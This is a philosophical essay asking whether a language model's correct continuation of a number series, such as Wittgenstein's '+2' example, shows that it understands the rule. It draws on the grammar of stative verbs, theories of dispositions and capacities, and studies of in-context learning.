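# Whether correct outputs show that a language model grasps a rule

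## The question, and the pupil who continues a series

The philosophical topic of rule-following concerns what it takes to act on a general instruction, and how an observer could tell that someone is doing so. Its best-known example comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953. A teacher wants a pupil to write series of numbers on command, beginning with the natural numbers. The pupil copies the figures 0 to 9, at first perhaps with the teacher guiding his hand, and then has to go on alone. He may write figures at random, or he may make a systematic mistake, such as writing 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4. If after some effort he goes on as everyone else does, and does so often rather than once in a hundred attempts, the teacher can say that he has mastered the system. Wittgenstein holds that nobody can state a limit for how far the pupil must get before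 the teacher has a right to say this.

Next the teacher introduces orders of the form "+n". At "+1" the pupil writes the natural numbers, and at "+2" he writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. He passes exercises and tests that go up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue "+2" past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher tells him to look at what he has done, but he points to the series and protests that he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands "+2" as other people would understand an order to begin by adding 2 and to make the step larger by 2 each time the series reaches another thousand. The two orders give the same terms up to 1000, so the teacher could not have learned from the exercises which one the pupil was following, if he was following either.

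Philosophers disagree about what the example proves. Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, separates two main readings. On the older one, which she finds in Michael Dummett, Crispin Wright and Saul Kripke, the example challenges the idea that a person can have something in mind that fixes the right answer in advance. On John McDowell's reading, it challenges only the misguided demand that someone who takes no part in counting or adding be able to read the rule off the written figures; people who do take part can know that a child is adding two. On both readings, an outsider who has only the figures cannot settle which rule produced them. Ginsborg herself proposes that going on with a series is more basic than applying a rule. A child comes to grasp "add two" partly by learning to write every other number, so the child can write the correct figures before having the grasp that a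 teacher is inclined to infer from them.

### The same task for a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Suppose someone gives one the opening "0, 2, 4, 6, 8", and it continues with 10, then 12, and past 1000 with 1002, 1004, 1006, where the pupil went astray. The model may have a lasting understanding of the rule, which these terms express, or we may be able to conclude only that it produced the right figures on this occasion. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) draw on Kripke's sceptic, who holds that no finite history of use picks out a single rule. They argue that success on any finite set of cases, including unfamiliar ones, does not by itself establish that a model has acquired the rule for the rest.

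To see what is at stake one has to know a little about where the figures come from. The software first splits a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives the step as a formula:

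$$y \sim p(y \mid P, x; \theta)$$

Here y is the next token, P is the prompt (the text that a user supplies, including any worked examples), x is the new case to complete, and θ stands for the weights, which are numbers inside the network. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the results come out right, as the computer scientist Stratos Idreos explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025). After training they stay fixed. Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), add that most such systems have no long-term memory they could edit while generating text. The activations, which are temporary values that the network computes from its weights for a particular text, change from one text to the next.

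Yet a model can pick up a pattern from its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. A user writes a few examples, and the model continues in the same manner, with no change to θ. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023) describes models completing sequences of numbers and even of arbitrary symbols. According to Dherin, Munn and colleagues in *Learning without training* (2025), in-context learning works for patterns that never occurred in training, by mechanisms that remain largely unknown. As a partial explanation, they show that in the kind of network they analyse, a run with the examples in the prompt is mathematically equivalent to a run without them on slightly altered weights, although the stored weights do not change.

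A teacher's exercises have a lasting effect on the pupil, but examples in a prompt leave the model's weights unchanged. Any general ability the model has to continue series is stored in those weights and carries over from one text to the next. Whatever is specific to "0, 2, 4, 6, 8" exists only in the activations for that text, unless the same series appears in another. Someone who credits the model with a lasting understanding of "add 2" ought to say whether they mean the general ability or what is specific to the series.

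Models do well on simple series. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) gave five leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, the first five terms of each of 724 integer series. The models had to state the regularity in one sentence rather than continue the series. All five described all 81 arithmetic series correctly. On 100 series of random numbers, the average success rate was 26.8%, even though answering that the series was random counted as a success. In the remaining cases, the models stated regularities that the numbers did not have. o3 itself judged the answers, so the percentages are approximate. A tendency to state a rule for any series cannot explain the correct answers on all the arithmetic series, but it does make a fluent statement of a rule weak evidence that the series has one.

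*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan et al., 2023) describes an older case that is closer to the pupil's. GPT-2 Small, an early and very small model from OpenAI, could continue series of number words such as "one two three", but seemed unable to get beyond twenty, with or without hyphens in the words. A test that ended at twenty would not have revealed this limit, just as the teacher's tests up to 1000 did not reveal the pupil's. However, the pupil continues consistently past 1000, following a different instruction, while GPT-2 Small appears to have been unable to continue the series.

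### Conforming to a rule and following it

A rule, as meant here, is a general instruction or function that determines the correct response for every case it covers, including cases nobody has met. Outputs conform to a rule when they agree with it, whatever produced them. A system follows a rule when it produces its outputs because of the rule. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Understanding "Rules"*, illustrate the difference with the planets. Physical laws describe a planet's orbit very well, but the planet does not use those laws to steer, so it conforms to them without following them.

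Nobody thinks planets follow the laws that describe their motion. Following a rule is harder to distinguish from merely conforming to it when either could produce the same behaviour. Hahn and Chater imagine two drivers who look the same to an onlooker when they stop at a red light, though one stops because he knows the traffic regulations and the other because he likes the colour.

Yamada (2010) points out in *Rule Following* that whatever a person does conforms to infinitely many rules, since for any condition that happens to hold, there is a rule that requires the action under that condition. The pupil's 1004 also conforms to some rule. So the important question about a correct series is whether the pupil wrote it because of the rule, and accounts disagree about what "because" means here.

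Hahn and Chater define rule-following causally. A person follows a rule if the best available theory of their behaviour includes an internal representation of the rule that helps to produce it. For example, one speaker might form the English past tense with a stored rule, "add -ed", and further rules for the irregular verbs. Another might have no rules and inflect each new verb in the same way as the most similar verb they already know. Both could produce the right form of a verb that neither had heard before, so success on a new case does not by itself show that a speaker used a rule. Hahn and Chater would also consider other evidence, such as what each method makes easy or hard to learn and how well it copes with errors in the examples.

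*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) defends a different view, taken from Wittgenstein, that to follow a rule is to belong to a practice in which other people can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. On this view, a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition. Because the thesis is about what following a rule is, no number of correct sums could refute it. It is less clear whether the thesis excludes language models. Barman and colleagues observe that people hold a human speaker to a rule through an ongoing practice, whereas a model under test is judged only against a frozen record of judgements about fixed cases. That seems right about the test, but less obviously right about a model in daily use, whose users object to its mistakes and get revised answers. A defender of the thesis would need to explain why that kind of correction does not count.

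A person can reach the right next term of a series in several ways. Wittgenstein has a man write down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another watches and tries to find the law of the series. The second man may write the next term, 41, after trying out formulas until n² + n − 1 fits, or after noticing that the differences are 4, 6, 8, 10. He may also just recognise the series, or continue it without saying anything.

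### Two systems that predict a fall

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo and three co-authors have devised an example in which what a system gets right and how it gets there pull in opposite directions. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. The first, LOOK-UP, is a lookup table: a store of ready answers, one for each input, with no general procedure. Its entries are observations of how far an object actually fell in one second, in two seconds and so on. The second, EQUATION, computes the distance from the physical law

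$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. For two seconds it gives 19.6 metres. The formula ignores the resistance of the air, though, and the objects behind the table's entries may well have met some. On the same test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%. (Chen and colleagues stipulate these figures; nobody has run the test.)

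Two scientists look at the results. Dr Benchmark thinks LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects, because it performs better. Dr Decode thinks EQUATION does, because something in its internal structure captures how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP's table has at best scattered traces of that relationship. They agree on all the facts, so another thousand test questions of the same kind would not settle their disagreement.

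They differ over whether accuracy, the share of correct answers, *constitutes* understanding or is only *evidence* of it. A football team wins by having more goals at the final whistle, whereas a half-time lead is only evidence that it will win, often good but sometimes misleading. If accuracy on the test is like the final score, then 83 beats 76, whatever we discover about how the two systems work inside. If it is like the half-time score, learning that LOOK-UP is a table gives us good reason to discount its lead.

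Dr Benchmark's position has a weak form and a better one. In the weak form, understanding is the score on this test, which hardly anyone believes. As Chen and colleagues note, researchers who give a model a set of reasoning problems usually want to attribute a general ability to reason, not mastery of those problems. In the better form, understanding is what a system can do across the whole range of cases, including those it has not met. Dr Benchmark can then change position, because the two systems differ on times that are not in the table. For 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP has no entry. But nobody can observe the whole range of cases, so any test score becomes evidence for an ability that extends past the test, and even a defender of Dr Benchmark has to infer that ability from the answers.

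The new case is also less decisive than it looks, because how much it proves depends on which rival explanations it can exclude. Suppose LOOK-UP can also take the midpoint between neighbouring entries and, for simplicity, that its entries match the formula. With entries of 19.6 metres at two seconds and 44.1 at three, it now answers 31.9 for 2.5 seconds. A marker who allows an error of five per cent would pass it. The amended table still has no representation of gravity or of the square of the time, but only a stricter marker, or a time well beyond the last entry, would expose it.

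A language model that writes 1002 after 1000 might resemble LOOK-UP, since its training text contains a great many number series. It might instead resemble EQUATION, or do some of each for different stretches of the series. Wittgenstein's pupil illustrates a possibility that neither system represents, a perfectly general procedure that differs from the intended one.

Some of the evidence on this question is conceptual. It concerns the grammar of the verbs "know" and "understand", how a state relates to the events that show it, and what a finite number of correct answers can rule out. The rest comes from experiments that test models on unfamiliar cases or compare how they state a rule with how they apply it, and from studies of the computations inside the models.

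## What the grammar of "know" and "understand" shows

A person watching a language model write 1002, 1004, 1006 can say "It is continuing the series" while the numbers appear. Few English speakers would say "It is understanding the rule". They would say "It understands the rule", and they could say this before the model had written anything or after it had stopped. In "Verbs and Times" (1957), the philosopher Zeno Vendler used contrasts like this one to sort verbs into four classes. There is good evidence that "understand" and "continue" belong to different classes, which would mean that "it understands" and "it continued the series" report different kinds of thing. It does not follow that nothing a model writes could establish that it understands.

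### Four classes of verb

Vendler started with the question "What are you doing?" *Verbs, Times and Objects*, a philosophical study written sixty years later, explains that in his scheme "I am walking" and "I am drawing" can answer this question, but "I am knowing" and "I am believing" cannot. "Know" and "believe" are verbs for *states*. A state may hold for a period of time, but it does not go on or happen during that period. Walking and drawing are processes, which consist of phases that follow one another.

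Some processes have a natural end and others do not. Walking is an *activity*, because someone who stops at any point has still walked. Walking to the shops is an *accomplishment*, because it is complete only on arrival, and someone who turns back halfway has not walked to the shops. Activities are also the same throughout, so someone who ran for an hour was running in every part of that hour. But someone who wrote a letter in an hour did not write the letter in any shorter part of it. Vendler's remaining class consists of *achievements*, such as reaching a summit or noticing a bird, which happen at an instant, so people don't ask how long someone noticed a bird for.

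Anthony Kenny arrived at a similar scheme in *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963). It includes states and activities but has no separate class for achievements. Kenny calls accomplishments "performances", but this report keeps "accomplishments" because "performance" already means what a system produces on an occasion. He separates activities from accomplishments by comparing tenses. If a man is walking, he has already walked, but if he is building a house, he has not yet built it.

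On these criteria, continuing the "+2" series is an activity, because the series has no last term. A model stopped after 1006 has still continued the series. Continuing it up to 2000 is an accomplishment, and a model that stops at 1006 has not done it. Both happen in phases, as the model adds one token after another. Understanding the rule has no such phases. A pupil may understand a rule partly or badly, but this is a matter of degree, not of being halfway through a process.

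The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* reports that linguists since Vendler have distinguished at least these four classes. Other classifications exist, but Rappaport Hovav (2006) observes that none has reached the same standing. It remains an open question what kind of thing the classes classify. They can hardly be classes of verbs alone, because "continue" changes class when a phrase supplies an end point.

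### The tests

Linguists have added many tests to Vendler's question. Lakoff's *Stative Adjectives and Verbs in English* (1966) contributed several, and David Dowty's *Word Meaning and Montague Grammar* (1979) collected them. Each test puts a verb into a fixed frame, and a speaker judges whether the result is normal English. A stative verb, one that reports a state, should sound wrong in the progressive ("she is knowing"), as an order, after "what she did was", with "deliberately", and after "persuaded her to". It should combine with "for an hour", which measures how long something lasted, but not with "in an hour", which measures how long something took. Its simple present should describe the present moment. "She knows the rule" describes her condition now, whereas "she walks to work" describes a habit and can be true when she isn't walking.

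The table gives the likely judgements of a speaker of standard English who meets each sentence without any special context.

| Test | know the rule | understand the rule | grasp the rule | continue the series | apply the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | odd | odd, unless the understanding is changing | only if it happens gradually | fine | fine |
| Imperative | odd | odd | odd | fine | fine |
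| "What she did was ..." | odd | odd | possible for the onset | fine | fine |
| "Deliberately" | odd | odd | odd | fine | fine |
| "Persuaded her to ..." | odd | odd | odd | fine | fine |
| "For an hour" | fine | fine | only for the resulting state | fine | fine, of repeated use |
| "In an hour" | only for coming to know | only for coming to understand | fine, for the onset | needs an end point | fine, of a particular case |
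| Simple present | true now | true now | true now | a habit | a habit |

"Know" and "understand" are stative verbs, while "continue the series" and "apply the rule" describe processes. "Grasp" can be used either way.

However, some of these tests detect agency, not stativity. "Flow" reports a process, since "the river is flowing" is good English. Yet nobody can persuade a river to flow, a river does not flow deliberately, and ordering it to flow makes little sense. "Know" fails the same three tests, so failing them does not show that it reports a state. According to *Event Classes*, a set of teaching notes on the subject, the imperative also excludes achievements, not only states.

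The test with "deliberately" is especially unreliable for a language model, because people disagree about whether a model does anything on purpose. Someone who thinks it does not will object to "the model deliberately continued the series" whether or not continuing a series is a process. The progressive, the two time phrases and the simple present are safer tests, because they work equally well for things that do nothing on purpose, such as rivers. "Understand" and "continue the series" still fall into different classes under these tests.

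### Sudden, growing and temporary understanding

"Understand" does not always report a state. In "Suddenly I understood," it reports an event at an instant, which makes it an achievement. *Event Classes* gives a way to tell achievements from accomplishments. If John painted the house in two hours, he was painting it throughout that time, but an ambassador who arrived in Moscow did not spend an hour arriving. "She understood the rule in an hour" resembles the ambassador's arrival. She may have spent the hour doing exercises, but she did not spend it understanding the rule.

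"Grasp" has the same two uses, and they are easier to confuse. "She grasped the rule at the third example" gives the time when she began to grasp it, while "she grasps the rule" describes the resulting state. A researcher who writes that a model grasped a pattern at the third example is therefore claiming both that something changed at that point and that the model was in a new state afterwards. A correct fourth term doesn't show either by itself, because the model could have guessed it by luck.

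The ban on the progressive is also less strict than textbooks suggest. "I'm understanding it better now" is normal. Hindsill (2007), in *Its a Process and an Event*, collects real examples with "know", which linguists often treat as the firmest case. A writer who hoped to direct the film of his own comic book said, recalling a meeting with its producers, "I'm knowing they're probably going to bump me". A basketball player said of a run of successful shots that he was knowing they were going in, not hoping. Hindsill does not offer a survey, but his impression is that such uses are common in some varieties of African American, Southern American and Indian English.

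Ney (1985), in *The Stative / Non-Stative Distinction and the Verbs of Cerebration in English*, shows that whether a sentence sounds acceptable can depend heavily on what was said before it. "I am believing that He will heal me" sounds wrong as an opening remark but better as a retort to "You don't believe that He will heal you." Ney also gives an answer to Vendler's question that contains "know". Asked what he was doing while the district attorney cross-examined him, a witness replies that he was "playing dumb, looking stupid and not knowing anything". Many of these verbs can likewise be used in the imperative in a reply, such as one telling someone to trust or to believe. Ney still rejects "Know that the end is in sight", and compares it with the familiar "Know thyself".

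Hindsill thinks these examples call for a different use of the test. A linguist should predict what a sentence would mean if someone said it, rather than declare it ungrammatical. The progressive of a stative verb usually presents the state as temporary or changing, as it does in his examples. He takes the idea from work by John Goldsmith and Erich Woisetschlaeger, who imagined a statue of Tom Paine on a street corner. A speaker who expects the city to move the statue can say that it "is standing" there, and one who thinks it will never move can say that it "stands" there. The statue may stay for the same length of time in both cases, so the verb form reflects how the speaker regards the situation.

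The grammar of "know" and "understand" doesn't show how long a state lasts. "He knew the number for ten seconds and then forgot it" is an ordinary sentence. This matters for in-context learning, because someone who says "the model understands the rule" may mean the general ability stored in its weights or only what its activations hold for one text. Either way they are attributing a state, so the stative verb gives no reason to prefer the longer-lasting one.

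### Two kinds of state

Maienborn later divided Vendler's states into two kinds in *On Davidsonian and Kimian States*. She named them after the philosophers Donald Davidson and Jaegwon Kim, who had different theories of events. "Sit", "stand" and "sleep" describe Davidsonian states, which are particular happenings in a broad sense, with a place as well as a time. "Know", "weigh" and "own" describe Kimian states, which are more like the fact that something has a certain property at a certain time.

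*Kimian states and the grammar of predicative adjectives*, a response to Maienborn, summarises her claim that verbs like "sit" behave in several respects like verbs for events, such as being able to follow a verb of perception. One can see Carol sleep, but one cannot see her know the answer. One can see her write it down and infer that she knows it. The summary adds that Maienborn's division differs from the familiar linguistic one between temporary and more permanent properties, so placing "know" in the Kimian group does not make knowledge permanent.

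On Maienborn's account, Kimian states do not enter into causal relations. If understanding is such a state, it cannot cause a model to write 1002. The definition of following a rule as producing outputs *because of* the rule can still apply, since "because" does not always introduce a cause in that narrow sense. For example, a shelf may give way because the books on it weigh too much, and "weigh" is in the same group as "know". The books push on the shelf, and the fact about their weight explains why it broke. Similarly, a network's weights and activations could cause its outputs, while the fact that the model understands the rule, if it is a fact, explains why the outputs came out right. Maienborn's distinction allows for this possibility but doesn't show whether a particular model is an instance of it.

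### From "it continued the series" to "it understands the rule"

The difference in category does mean that understanding a rule cannot be the same thing as producing certain figures on a certain occasion. Producing the figures has phases and comes to an end, but a pupil who understands the rule does not stop understanding it when she puts down her pen. This counts against the weak form of Dr Benchmark's position, which equates understanding with the score on a particular test, because sitting the test is an event.

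An inference from an event to a state can still be sound. A parcel's weight is a state and the movement of a kitchen scale's needle is an event, but people rightly read the weight off the needle, because the needle of a working scale would have stopped somewhere else if the parcel had been lighter. On a broken scale the inference fails, although the weight is still a state and the movement is still an event, so the difference in category cannot be what makes the inference bad. For a model, the inference depends on whether it would have written something else if it had not understood the rule, and tests on verbs have no bearing on that.

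The tests also do not show that a model lacks understanding. "The model understands the rule" and "the model does not understand the rule" are both normal English sentences, and the tests classify them in the same way.

Stativity also doesn't distinguish mental states from other things that hold over time. "This machine adds" is true of a pocket calculator in a drawer, even when it isn't adding anything, so the sentence doesn't report a process. Linguists treat habitual sentences like this as stative even when their verbs are not. "Salt dissolves in water" describes a disposition and "the calculator is able to add" describes a capacity, and both count as stative too. (Gilbert Ryle's view that knowledge is largely dispositional would fit this pattern well.) The lookup table that predicts falls also has states, since it contains an entry for two seconds and lacks one for 2.5. The ability account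 and the internal-structure account are therefore both compatible with every judgement in the table of tests, though they disagree about whether the state is an ability or a form of internal organisation.

Habitual sentences can also hide an inference. Suppose a researcher gives a model ten arithmetic series and notes that it continued all ten. In her summary, she writes that the model "continues arithmetic series". The change of tense turns a report of ten events into a claim about what the model does in general, including on series she never tried. If someone else later writes that the model "knows how arithmetic series work", she has already done much of the generalising. GPT-2 Small, an early model, could continue number words but apparently not past twenty, so "it continued the series up to twelve" could be true of it while "it continues series of number words" would need serious qualification.

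Some event verbs also do more than describe the evidence. "The model applied the rule" implies not only that the outputs conform to the rule but that the model used the rule to produce them, which is the point in dispute. "Continued the series correctly" does not imply this. Both phrases pass the tests for a process, so whether a phrase describes an event or a state does not determine whether it reports what an observer has seen or what an observer has inferred.

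### Can English verbs tell us what understanding is?

*Verbs, Times and Objects* assumes that Vendler's grammatical enquiry is a study of concepts and not of accidental features of English. It describes its own subject as "temporal reality itself", approached through how people conceive of it. *Aspectual Classes and Aspectual Composition* similarly describes Vendler's classification as basically one of situations in the world as people perceive and understand them, for which he happened to offer linguistic criteria.

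It is reasonable to consult grammar here, because the way people use the word "understand" helps to fix what it means to ask whether a model understands a rule. If a theorist claimed that understanding is a half-second burst of activity in a network, the theorist would have to explain what people are talking about when they say that a pupil has understood long division since last spring. In Spanish, *sabía* usually means "knew" and *supe* usually means "found out". Both are past tenses of the same verb, so Spanish uses tense to mark the difference between being in a state and entering it, which English often leaves to context. This suggests that the distinction is not peculiar to English, even if the test with "-ing" is.

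An opposing argument is that if "I'm knowing" is standard in some dialects, a philosopher who bases a theory of knowledge on its oddness may be relying on the habits of one social group. Ney quotes the linguist James McCawley's remark that any teacher who presents an "ungrammatical" sentence can expect some student to think of a context in which it is quite normal. Even if all speakers agreed, their usage would not establish what knowledge is. People everywhere talk about the sun rising, even though it only appears to rise because the Earth turns. Perhaps a person who "knows" a rule has nothing lasting inside that corresponds to it, and works it out afresh from remembered examples whenever she needs it. If psychologists found that, we would probably keep using the stative verb, even though it would be a poor guide to what happens in her head.

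Ryle's account of seeing gives another reason for caution, because he generalised from too few uses of "see". He argued that seeing is not a state or process because "see" works like "find" and "win", which report instantaneous successes. Vendler agreed that "see" sometimes means "spot", but he imagined a witness who is asked how long he saw the killer and replies that he is tall and saw the killer all the time the killer was in the courtroom. Here "saw" reports a state. A philosopher who considered only "she understands" or only "suddenly I understood" could make the same mistake about understanding.

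The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they mostly have different properties in mind. *Verbs, Times and Objects* covers only what it calls manifest temporal properties, which a person can recognise by reflecting on their own experience without making an inference. For example, a reader can recognise in this way that reading a sentence took a few moments, but not that it depended on electrical activity of a certain frequency in the brain. Grammar is fairly good evidence about manifest properties, such as whether understanding has phases or can continue through a night's sleep, but it is no evidence about how a brain or a network produces its answers. When the subject is a language model, the human speakers who describe it are the ones reflecting, so their verbs show what they would be attributing to the model if they said that it understood.

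## States and their manifestations

If understanding "+2" is a state and writing 1002 is an event, it is natural to suppose that the state produced the event. An imagined speaker in section 146 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* holds this view. The speaker says that understanding the system cannot consist in continuing the series up to any particular number, because that is only applying the understanding. According to the speaker, the understanding itself is a state from which the correct use comes.

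Wittgenstein suspects that the speaker is thinking of how a series follows from an algebraic formula. But people can apply the same formula in different ways, and a written instruction for applying it would be another formula that someone has to apply. So a pupil can have the formula in mind and still write the wrong numbers, and how he applies it is still a criterion of whether he understands.

### Knowing chess between moves

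The speaker tries again from his own case, saying that he knows which series he means without checking how far he has written it out, since the series is infinite and he has written only a finite part. Wittgenstein asks in reply whether he knows this day and night, or only while he is thinking of the rule.

In a note printed beside section 149, Wittgenstein asks the same question about chess. Does someone know how to play all the time, or only while making a move? If the knowledge exists only during moves, it lasts a few seconds at a time, and each time it has to include the whole of chess, even the rules that the move doesn't involve. He remarks how strange it would be for knowing chess to take so much less time than playing a game. Most people would say that a chess player knows the game all the time, even when she is asleep, and this answer causes no trouble until someone asks what has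 been going on in her all that time.

In a second note, Wittgenstein compares understanding with pain. A person can have been in continuous pain since yesterday, and a doctor can ask when it got less. People say that they have understood a word since yesterday, but it sounds odd to add "continuously" or to ask when they stopped understanding it. Wittgenstein allows that understanding can be interrupted and asks in what cases we would say so. Concussion might be one. Ordinary sleep is not, although sound sleep interrupts most people's awareness of a toothache. The blog post *wittgenstein and chess* (2018) quotes another remark of his, that if knowing how to play chess is a state of mind, it has to be a "hypothetical state". Presumably he means that to say a player is in this state is to say what she would do if she sat down at a board.

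### "Now I can go on"

But understanding can also come in an instant. The man who watches someone write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 suddenly exclaims "Now I can go on!" The formula n² + n − 1 may have occurred to him at that moment, but that is not the same as understanding, because a formula can also occur to someone who does not understand it, such as a child who has seen it on a poster and has never learned what the small 2 means. Wittgenstein then considers whether understanding is a process hidden behind the formula. He objects that even if he found something that happened in every case of understanding, he would have no reason to say that this was the understanding. When the formula occurs to the man, circumstances such as his schooling in algebra justify him in saying that he can go on.

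Schroeder (2018), in *Wittgenstein and His Legacy*, argues that a person can grasp an infinite series in a flash without having all its terms in mind at once, which would be impossible. The hidden process is tempting because such a grasp seems to require it. A teacher who orders "+2" means the pupil to write 1002 after 1000, even if he never thought of that step. Similarly, two people may have just the same thoughts when they say "Let's play chess", though one of them, whose English is poor, means backgammon. They differ in what they would do if somebody set up the pieces. People can apply a formula without a further formula to explain it because training has given them basic skills, which do not rest on further information.

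### Two criteria for a state of an apparatus

One can still say that knowledge is a state of the brain. In section 149 Wittgenstein says that people who call knowing the alphabet a state of the mind are thinking of a mental apparatus, perhaps the brain, whose state explains what the person does. Such a state is called a disposition. But he objects that there ought then to be two criteria for it, one of which is knowing how the apparatus is constructed, apart from what it does. He also warns against using "conscious" and "unconscious" to distinguish a pain from a disposition, since that makes knowing the alphabet sound like a pain that nobody notices.

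You can find out that a music box plays "Greensleeves" by winding it up and listening, or by opening the lid and reading the positions of the pins on the cylinder. The pins explain the tune because someone can identify their arrangement without hearing it. Suppose somebody says that a child recites the alphabet because her brain is in the alphabet-knowing state, but can specify that state only as whichever one leads to correct recitals. We learn nothing from this explanation that we didn't already know from the recitals.

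The two criteria are also unlikely to have equal standing. Schroeder explains that Wittgenstein distinguished a *criterion* from a *symptom*. A criterion is good, though not infallible, evidence of a condition because of what the word for that condition means, whereas a symptom is something that experience has shown to accompany the condition. Correct use is a criterion of understanding. If neuroscientists found a pattern in the brains of everyone who can add, it would begin as a symptom, because they could only have found it by first picking out the people who can add. It might later become so reliable that people used it as a second criterion, which might then conflict with correct use.

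### Is understanding a state at all?

Philosophers disagree about how far Wittgenstein denies that understanding is a state. Warren Goldfarb reads him as trying to persuade us that, in some sense, understanding is not a particular or definite state. Yet Goldfarb adds that surely a person who understands a word is in a particular state, the state of understanding it. In *Are meaning, understanding, etc. definite states?*, McDowell (2010) complains that Goldfarb never returns to this admission. McDowell thinks a pupil who understands "+2" is in a definite state at that moment. On his reading, Wittgenstein rejects only the idea that this state is something in the mind that could be described without mentioning the rule and that must then somehow produce the right numbers.

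Brandt (2014), in *How Not to Read Philosophical Investigations*, thinks that McDowell is right to resist Goldfarb but gives the wrong reasons. Brandt thinks both overlook Wittgenstein's claim that understanding is a kind of ability, because they assume that Wittgenstein wanted only to cure confusions, not to make claims. Section 150 of the *Investigations* supports Brandt, since Wittgenstein says there that the grammar of "knows" is closely related to that of "can", "is able to" and "understands". NPTEL's *Later Wittgenstein*, a course text that draws on the commentators Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, makes the stronger claim that understanding a word is an ability and therefore not a mental state.

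That last step seems unnecessary, since "is able to" is itself stative and section 150 doesn't rule out calling an ability a state. McDowell and Brandt could agree on that and still differ over what else there is to say. On the ability reading, an investigator should look at what the pupil can do. McDowell's reading allows "he understands the rule" to be a plain fact about the pupil, but gives her no way to establish it when she doubts it. Marie McGinn raises the related worry that his reading may bring back a form of platonism, roughly the view that a rule fixes its own applications whatever people do with it. McDowell replies that this objection depends on wanting to explain understanding in terms of something else. We can perhaps do without such an explanation for a human pupil, but it is harder to see how we could for a language model, because people disagree about whether it understands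 anything to begin with.

### Dispositions, capacities and vehicles

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) contains the best-known attempt to explain knowledge by what a person would do. To call a glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Some dispositions show up in only one way, but Ryle points out that many show up in indefinitely many ways. A hard object, for example, resists pressure, makes a sharp sound when struck, and hurts anyone who walks into it. Understanding "+2" is a disposition of this kind. A pupil can show it by continuing the series from 3,000, spotting a mistake in a friend's series, or counting socks in pairs. A test that only requires the next number samples one kind of manifestation.

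Ryle also explains how a single success can mislead. A drunk man at a chessboard may make the one move that ruins his opponent's plan. Spectators will call it luck if they know that most of his moves when drunk break the rules or have no bearing on the game. To judge whether a marksman's bull's-eye was a fluke, they would consider his other shots, his past record, his explanations and the advice he gives to the person next to him. Ryle thought that a modest number of such varied performances was generally enough to tell skill from luck.

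Gilbert Ryle denied that a disposition is a further fact behind the performances that manifest it. He called a statement about a disposition an "inference ticket", which entitles people to move from some observations to others. The Australian philosopher D. M. Armstrong objected, in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), that a disposition must be an actual state of the thing that has it. If an ordinary glass and a toughened one stay in a cupboard and are never struck, it is still true that the ordinary one would have shattered if struck and the toughened one would not. Something about the glasses as they stand in the cupboard seems to account for this difference.

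Anthony Kenny's later work, especially *The Metaphysics of Mind* (1989), partly supports both sides. He separates a capacity from its exercise and from its *vehicle*, the physical ingredient or structure that gives a thing the capacity. Whisky exercises its capacity to intoxicate when somebody gets drunk, and the vehicle of that capacity is the alcohol. One can weigh the alcohol and locate it in the bottle, but it makes no sense to weigh the capacity. According to Kenny, behaviourists mistakenly reduce the mind to its exercises in behaviour, and some materialists mistakenly reduce it to its vehicle, the brain. Armstrong's glasses show that there has to be a vehicle, but not that the vehicle is the same thing as the capacity, since a drink containing a different drug could also intoxicate.

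Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance may look like the distinction between a state and its manifestations. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), competence is a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance is the actual use of language in concrete situations. Lapses of attention, slips and memory limits affect performance but are not part of competence. "The cheese the mouse the cat chased ate was stale" follows the rules of English, but most people lose track of it halfway through. Chomsky would say they know the rules but run out of memory. A person who multiplies correctly on paper but fails in her head is in a similar position.

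Chomsky denies that competence is an ability, and he argued the point against Kenny in *Rules and Representations* (1980). Suppose a brain injury leaves someone unable to speak or understand English, and he recovers both abilities without new lessons when the injury heals. Chomsky says that the patient lost the ability but must have kept his knowledge of English, or he would have had to learn it again. A defender of Kenny can reply that the patient kept only the ability's vehicle, the brain structure that underlies it, in a damaged state, and that he did not know English until he recovered. I know of no fact about the patient that would decide between these descriptions.

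### A packed glass and a copied answer

Even a simple disposition such as fragility is hard to define. In "How to Speak of the Colors" (1992), the philosopher Mark Johnston described a fragile glass protected by packing inside it. The glass will not break if someone strikes it, but it is still fragile, which is why somebody packed it. The packing *masks* the disposition. "It would break if struck" is therefore too simple a definition of fragility, and a state can exist through a whole series of tests without showing itself.

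A pupil who understands the rule "+2" may write nothing because he is frightened of the teacher. Similarly, a language model that understands it may fail to write 1002 after 1000 because its instructions tell it to answer only in French verse. In both cases something masks the ability, as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. But someone who believes the model understands the rule could explain away any failure this way, so they need independent evidence of a mask. The best evidence comes from removing it. If the model continues the series once the instruction is gone, the explanation was a good one. Instructions in a prompt cannot have destroyed an ability stored in the weights, but further training might have.

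Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance requires telling a slip from a gap in someone's knowledge, but Wittgenstein observes in section 143 of the *Philosophical Investigations* that there is no sharp line between a random mistake and a systematic one. A pupil who goes wrong at every third carry might be careless or might have the wrong rule for carrying.

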